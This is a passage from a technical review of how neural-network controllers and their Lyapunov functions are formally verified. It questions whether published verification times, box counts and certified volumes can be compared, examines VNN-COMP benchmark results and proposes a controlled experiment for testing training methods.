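2. Choose a positive-definite matrix Q and solve PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. If the linear part is stable, xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function for it.
3. For the full system, the derivative of xᵀPx is −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).
4. By the mean value theorem, ‖g(x)‖ is at most G‖x‖, where G is the largest norm of g's matrix of partial derivatives between the equilibrium and x. The derivative is therefore at most −(q − 2‖P‖G)‖x‖², where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q.

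So the solver only has to show that 2‖P‖G is less than q. This condition no longer contains the factor ‖x‖², which made the original margin vanish at the equilibrium. The margin is now largest there, because G is zero at the equilibrium and q is a fixed positive number.

For example, let ẋ = −x + x³, with Q = 1 and P = ½. The derivative of ½x² is −x² + x⁴, and a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 can't confirm that this is negative within about 0.1 of the target. The new condition, 3x² < 1, holds for |x| < 0.577, and its margin is largest at zero. An ordinary check can cover the states from 0.1 outwards, and the two proofs together show that the state converges.

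The proofs can be combined only if the excluded ball lies inside a sublevel set of xᵀPx where the new condition holds. Every trajectory that reaches the ball then converges to the equilibrium.

The argument requires the linear part to be stable, which rules out a system like ẋ = −x³ that converges but has A = 0. It also requires the controlled system to be differentiable near the target, so it doesn't cover a ReLU controller with a kink at the target. Liu and colleagues study systems without a trainable controller, but a designer could apply the same check once joint training ends.

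Chang and colleagues' linear controllers and smooth dynamics fit these requirements well, so a short extra check might well complete their pendulum proof. The check can't help if the target is not an equilibrium, a problem that Li and colleagues found in the path-following code. For example, the controller u = −x + 0.01 from earlier settles at 0.01 instead of zero, and a verifier that ignores every state within 0.1 of zero can't detect this.

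In November 2026, Ledesma Martin and Pauli still excluded a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They state that under suitable conditions the state ends up near the equilibrium, which they call practical stability, but that the check doesn't prove it converges. But their definition of a certified region of attraction requires convergence, and the proposition behind it assumes that V decreases at every state except the equilibrium. The areas they report are therefore for a weaker property than the one they define.

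Verification also looks easier when the designer leaves out a larger region near the origin. In the one-coordinate example with u = −x and V = |x|, the interval proof takes 25 boxes to cover x from 0.1 to 1, but only 17 if it starts from 0.2. The controller is the same in both cases, so the second proof needs fewer boxes only because it proves a weaker claim.

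## How is ease of verification measured, and are the published figures comparable?

Leaving out states near the target can make verification look easier. A faster verifier, a smaller region of interest or a stronger motor can also shorten the verification time or lower the box count. Few published comparisons hold all of these fixed, so most can't show how much a training method helped.

### What each measure misses

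Researchers use six main measures:

| Measure | What it counts | What can change it besides the training method |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Seconds until the proof is finished | Computer, start-up time, version of the verifier |
| Boxes visited | Boxes the verifier has to bound | Kind of bound, rule for choosing cuts, boxes loaded in advance |
| Certification rounds | Verification attempts until one succeeds | Amount of training in each round |
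| Success rate | Share of runs that end in a proof within a time limit | The limit, number of runs |
| Share settled without splitting | Share of training boxes that pass at once | How finely training has cut the easy parts |
| Certified volume | Size of the region with a proof | Region of interest, units, dimension |

Wall-clock time matters most to a designer, but on small systems, starting the verifier can take up much of it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, measured a start-up time of 6.0 seconds for α,β-CROWN. Shi and colleagues report shorter times than this for six of their nine systems when the verifier loads the boxes from training, the shortest being 1.8 seconds. Either their computer starts the verifier faster or their times exclude start-up.

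Yang and colleagues appear to include start-up in their times, since they say it took up most of one 11.3-second run. If the two groups timed their runs differently, the effect is large on the pendulum with the strong motor. Adding 6 seconds for start-up to the other group's 1.8 seconds cuts the speed-up over Yang and colleagues' 33 seconds from 18-fold to about 4-fold. On the planar quadrotor, the same correction only reduces the speed-up from 81-fold to 72-fold.

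The number of boxes doesn't depend on the computer, but it can be compared only between runs that use the same bounds and the same rule for cutting boxes. Yang and colleagues give no box counts, so readers can compare their networks with later ones only by verification time.

The share of boxes settled without splitting is a poor guide to how much work the verifier has left. In Shi and colleagues' results, this share is 95.6 percent for both the planar take-off and landing aircraft and the planar quadrotor, but the verifier then visited 41 million boxes for the aircraft and 154 million for the quadrotor. The share was lower for path tracking with strong steering (98.4 percent) than for the pendulum with only an angle sensor (99.7 percent), yet path tracking needed fewer than half as many further boxes.

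Certification rounds include both training and verification, and a method that needs fewer rounds can take just as long overall, as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks did. Success rates are usually based on few runs. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 74 percent when ten out of ten runs succeed, and as low as 37 percent when three out of three do.

A success rate also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In the 2025 competition, the tool NNV returned "proved" for 190 of 200 image-classification properties, more than any other tool. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, once with exact checks of the counterexamples and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's 190 answers counted as wrong, and its score on that benchmark fell from the highest to the lowest. Lyapunov proofs have a similar problem near the equilibrium,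 where the decrease margin can be smaller than such a tolerance.

Certified volume shows how useful a proof is, but the published volumes are often estimates. Shi and colleagues lay a grid over a box-shaped region of interest, count the share of points in the certified region and multiply that share by the box's volume. For the quadrotor with lidar, the region they attribute to Yang and colleagues fills about 0.0007 percent of the box. A grid with eight points along each of the eight coordinates has nearly 17 million points, but only about 110 would lie in a region that small. The Lyapunov function V is quadratic for this system, so if its ellipsoidal sublevel set fits inside the box, a simple formula gives the exact volume.

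### The same networks under two verifiers

Yang and colleagues' test of Wu and colleagues' networks, described earlier, best shows how much the choice of verifier affects verification time. Replacing the MILP-based verifier with α,β-CROWN made verification 3.5 times faster on the cart-pole and 9 times faster on the planar take-off and landing aircraft, with no change in training. For comparison, certified training made verification 2 to 3 times faster on the pendulums and path tracking when the verifier did not load the training boxes.

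Even this test probably changed more than the solver, because Yang and colleagues appear to have checked their own condition, which is less strict than the one Wu and colleagues' verifier checks. The difference in time may therefore come partly from the less strict condition and partly from running on a graphics processor.

### Times carried over from an earlier paper

Shi and colleagues' main table lists verification times for Wu and colleagues' networks of 11.3 seconds for the pendulum, 11.7 seconds for path tracking and 2.2 minutes for the cart-pole. These match the times Yang and colleagues reported using α,β-CROWN (129 seconds for the cart-pole, which rounds to 2.2 minutes), not those from Wu and colleagues' own verifier. Shi and colleagues say where they obtained the networks but not the times, and new measurements would be unlikely to match all three exactly.

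All five times that Yang and colleagues printed for their own networks also reappear unchanged. α,β-CROWN has improved since 2024, and its developers say in Kaulen and colleagues' report that the Clip-and-Verify method can cut the total time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. If Shi and colleagues timed their own networks with a newer version, some of the speed-up they attribute to training comes from the verifier.

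The total times that Shi and colleagues compare may combine measurements from two different computers. They ran Yang and colleagues' released code themselves to measure training time, but the verification times match those printed in 2024. Neither paper names the graphics processor its authors used.

Reverifying all the networks with one version of α,β-CROWN on one computer would produce comparable figures. Yang and colleagues' networks would take roughly ten hours at their original speed, nearly all of it for the quadrotor with lidar.

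### Systems with the same name

Systems with the same name often differ between papers. Yang and colleagues compare their certified region for the pendulum with those of several earlier methods, each verified over the region used in its own paper. Yang and colleagues used a square 24 units wide, while Chang and colleagues used a disc of radius 6, which has an area of 113. Yang and colleagues' certified region has an area of 239, so Chang and colleagues could not have matched it even if they had certified every state in their disc.

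The box to be verified for the planar take-off and landing aircraft has changed even more. Wu and colleagues intended to verify a box from −1 to 1 in all six coordinates, which has a volume of 64. Shi and colleagues use a box with at least 42 times that volume.

The motor's torque limit also matters when comparing figures. Yang and colleagues describe two experiments on the pendulum whose controller sees only the angle. In the main one, the torque limit is a third of gravity's maximum torque, and the region of interest is a box with a volume of 2.5. In the other, the torque limit is about four times higher, and the box for the quadratic V has a volume of 23.4. Shi and colleagues list the lower torque limit with the larger box, and report a volume of 6.26 for Yang and colleagues' certified region. That region is too large to fit inside the smaller box, so the printed 94 seconds and the volume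 of 6.26 may come from different experiments.

The published descriptions of the lidar quadrotor's sensor also differ. Yang and colleagues describe six rays, while Shi and colleagues list four but say they follow the earlier settings. With fewer rays, the verifier has fewer sensor functions to bound. The released code may differ from one of these descriptions, so the two groups may still have verified the same system.

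Even within one paper, different time steps can make verification times hard to compare. Shi and colleagues use steps of 0.05 seconds for the pendulum with full state information, but 0.01 seconds for the pendulum with only an angle sensor. A shorter step gives V less time to fall. In the one-coordinate running example, the interval proof needs 25 boxes with x⁺ = x + 0.1u and 117 with x⁺ = x + 0.02u. The missing speed measurement is therefore not the only reason the pendulum with the angle sensor takes longer to verify.

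### The quadrotor's angle range

Yang and colleagues let the planar quadrotor tilt by up to π/2 in either direction, while the newer paper by Shi and colleagues gives a limit of π. If both figures are correct, the newer paper's region of interest is twice as large, and the verifier has to cover more states.

The number of boxes at the start of training suggests that π is a misprint. For the pendulum and path tracking, Shi and colleagues list 58,080 and 40,400 boxes, which are 241² − 1 and 201² − 1, so each looks like a square grid with one box missing. A grid with an odd number of boxes per side has a box at its centre, where the equilibrium lies.

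The counts for their other systems fit the same idea. Leave a narrow gap around the equilibrium value of each coordinate. Count the boxes where the first coordinate is outside its gap, then those where the first is inside but the second is outside, and so on, cutting each gap in half. The small central box, where every coordinate is inside its gap, is left over. For the quadrotor, with pieces at most 0.8 long, a tilt limit of π/2 gives

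12,800 + 12,800 + 12,800 + 6,400 + 1,280 + 256 = 46,336 boxes,

which is exactly the printed number. A limit of π gives 84,736. No other piece length makes the count for π match.

The same arithmetic suggests that training skipped a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, although Shi and colleagues describe the boxes as covering the whole region of interest. The final verification may have covered this neighbourhood separately. If not, the proof has the same kind of gap as several of the earlier proofs.

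### Why time divided by volume misleads

Dividing verification time by certified volume seems a fair way to compare a fast proof of a small region with a slower proof of a large one. On a single system, it can correct the obvious error of comparing times alone. Wu and colleagues' pendulum networks took 11.3 seconds to verify and Yang and colleagues' took 33, but the certified areas were 53 and 239, so Yang and colleagues' networks took less time per unit of area.

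The ratio of proof time to certified volume can't be compared across systems, because volume depends on the units and the number of coordinates. Measuring the pendulum's angle and angular speed in degrees instead of radians multiplies its certified area by about 3,300 without changing the proof. In the published units, Shi and colleagues' proofs took 0.004 seconds per unit of volume for the pendulum and 2.6 billion for the quadrotor with lidar, mostly because the lidar quadrotor's eight coordinates have tiny ranges.

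Even within a single system, the ratio exaggerates progress in high dimensions. For the quadrotor with lidar, multiplying Shi and colleagues' 11-fold speed-up by their 164-fold gain in volume gives an improvement of about 1,800-fold. Using the 1.9-fold gain in average width instead gives about 21-fold.

Verification time also does not always grow in proportion to volume. In the running example, the interval proof needs 25 boxes for x from 0.1 to 1, and extending it to 2 adds only about seven, because the margin grows with x and allows wider boxes. If the same scaling held in eight dimensions, each doubling of the region's width would add one layer of boxes but multiply its volume by 256. The time per unit of volume would therefore fall sharply, even with the same controller and V.

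A fairer comparison would use the same set of states for every controller and its Lyapunov function, and measure how long it takes to certify all of them. If this isn't possible, it is more useful to report the verification time and the average width of the region separately than as a ratio.

### The competition benchmark

The yearly neural network verification competition avoids several of these problems because the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, with the same time limits. One of its benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, uses the planar quadrotor with ReLU dynamics mentioned earlier, with a single controller and Lyapunov function. In each of its 80 instances, a tool must prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold wherever V lies between two given values, or find a state in that region where they fail.

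In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues list no result for any other tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists five tools:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 0 |
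| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Agate's developer blames its poor results partly on a bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

Only two tools completed any proofs, although the problem has six inputs and 275 parameters. Some of the competition's image classifiers have millions of parameters, yet several tools proved many of their properties. Those properties usually concern small changes to one image, whereas each Lyapunov instance covers a whole ring of states. Finding a counterexample takes only one state in the ring, which may be why NNV and PyRAT found some but completed no proofs.

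Every tool worked on the same trained pair, so these results compare verifiers and can't show whether another training method would have produced a pair that was easier to verify. They also don't show which of the two best tools is faster, because a proof earns ten points whether it takes one second or the full time limit, which averages about 27 seconds per instance.

The choice of networks may also favour some tools. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark, and its networks were trained on bounds that their software computes. Gowal and colleagues warned that networks trained this way can be easy for one kind of verifier and hard for another. Vibecheck's perfect result shows that a second tool can handle them, but that tool also uses bound propagation with slopes optimised in the style of α,β-CROWN.

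Another benchmark, from the developers of the tool CORA, is better suited to comparing training methods. Its nine classifiers share one architecture, with seven layers of 250 units, and cover three image datasets and three training methods: ordinary training, training on interval bounds, and training on sets of inputs. The competition's tables combine the results for all nine networks into one score per tool. Grouping those results by training method would show which method made the networks easier to verify. No competition benchmark allows this comparison for controllers trained jointly with a Lyapunov function.

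### A fair test of a training choice

To isolate one training choice, an experiment must vary that choice alone. It could run as follows:

1. Train two versions from the same ten random seeds, with the same system, time step, input limits, network sizes, decrease rate κ and number of updates.
2. Fix a set of states that every pair must certify. For each pair, use the smallest ρ whose sublevel set contains that set.
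3. Verify all twenty pairs with one version of one verifier on one computer, with the same region of interest, numerical tolerance, excluded neighbourhood and time limit.
4. Record the boxes visited, the time after start-up and the decrease margin, and compare medians.

The second step keeps a method from ranking higher by certifying a smaller region. Medians are useful because some runs will reach the time limit. A run stopped at two hours would have taken longer by an unknown amount, but the median is still exact as long as more than half of the runs finish. An average over only the successful runs would leave out the hard cases a method fails on, which would make the method look faster.

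Using the same seeds for both versions allows a simple statistical test. If the training choice made no difference, the new version would be faster for all ten seeds only about once in 1,024 experiments. With five seeds, this would happen about once in 32 experiments.

CT-BaB would be a good first candidate. Its loss already contains a certified bound and a pointwise violation for each box, so the comparison version could drop the certified bound and give the pointwise part full weight. Both versions would keep the same region term and box-splitting method. Each training run took Shi and colleagues 1.5 hours, so twenty runs on the planar quadrotor would take 30 hours. Verifying all twenty, with a limit of two hours per proof, would add at most 40 hours.

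Reusing the boxes from training can help the verifier even if the networks themselves are no easier to verify. Verifying each controller and its Lyapunov function both with and without their own boxes would separate these two effects. Testing them with a different verifier, such as a MILP solver on a smaller system, would show whether the networks are easier to verify in general or only with the bounds used in training.

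Even this design would not show whether the speed-up came from the controller or from V. A third version could take a working controller from ordinary counterexample-guided training, keep it fixed and train only V on the certified bounds. If verification then became nearly as fast as with joint training, most of the speed-up would come from a better V. If it remained slow, or if training found no valid V, the speed-up would depend on being able to change the controller.
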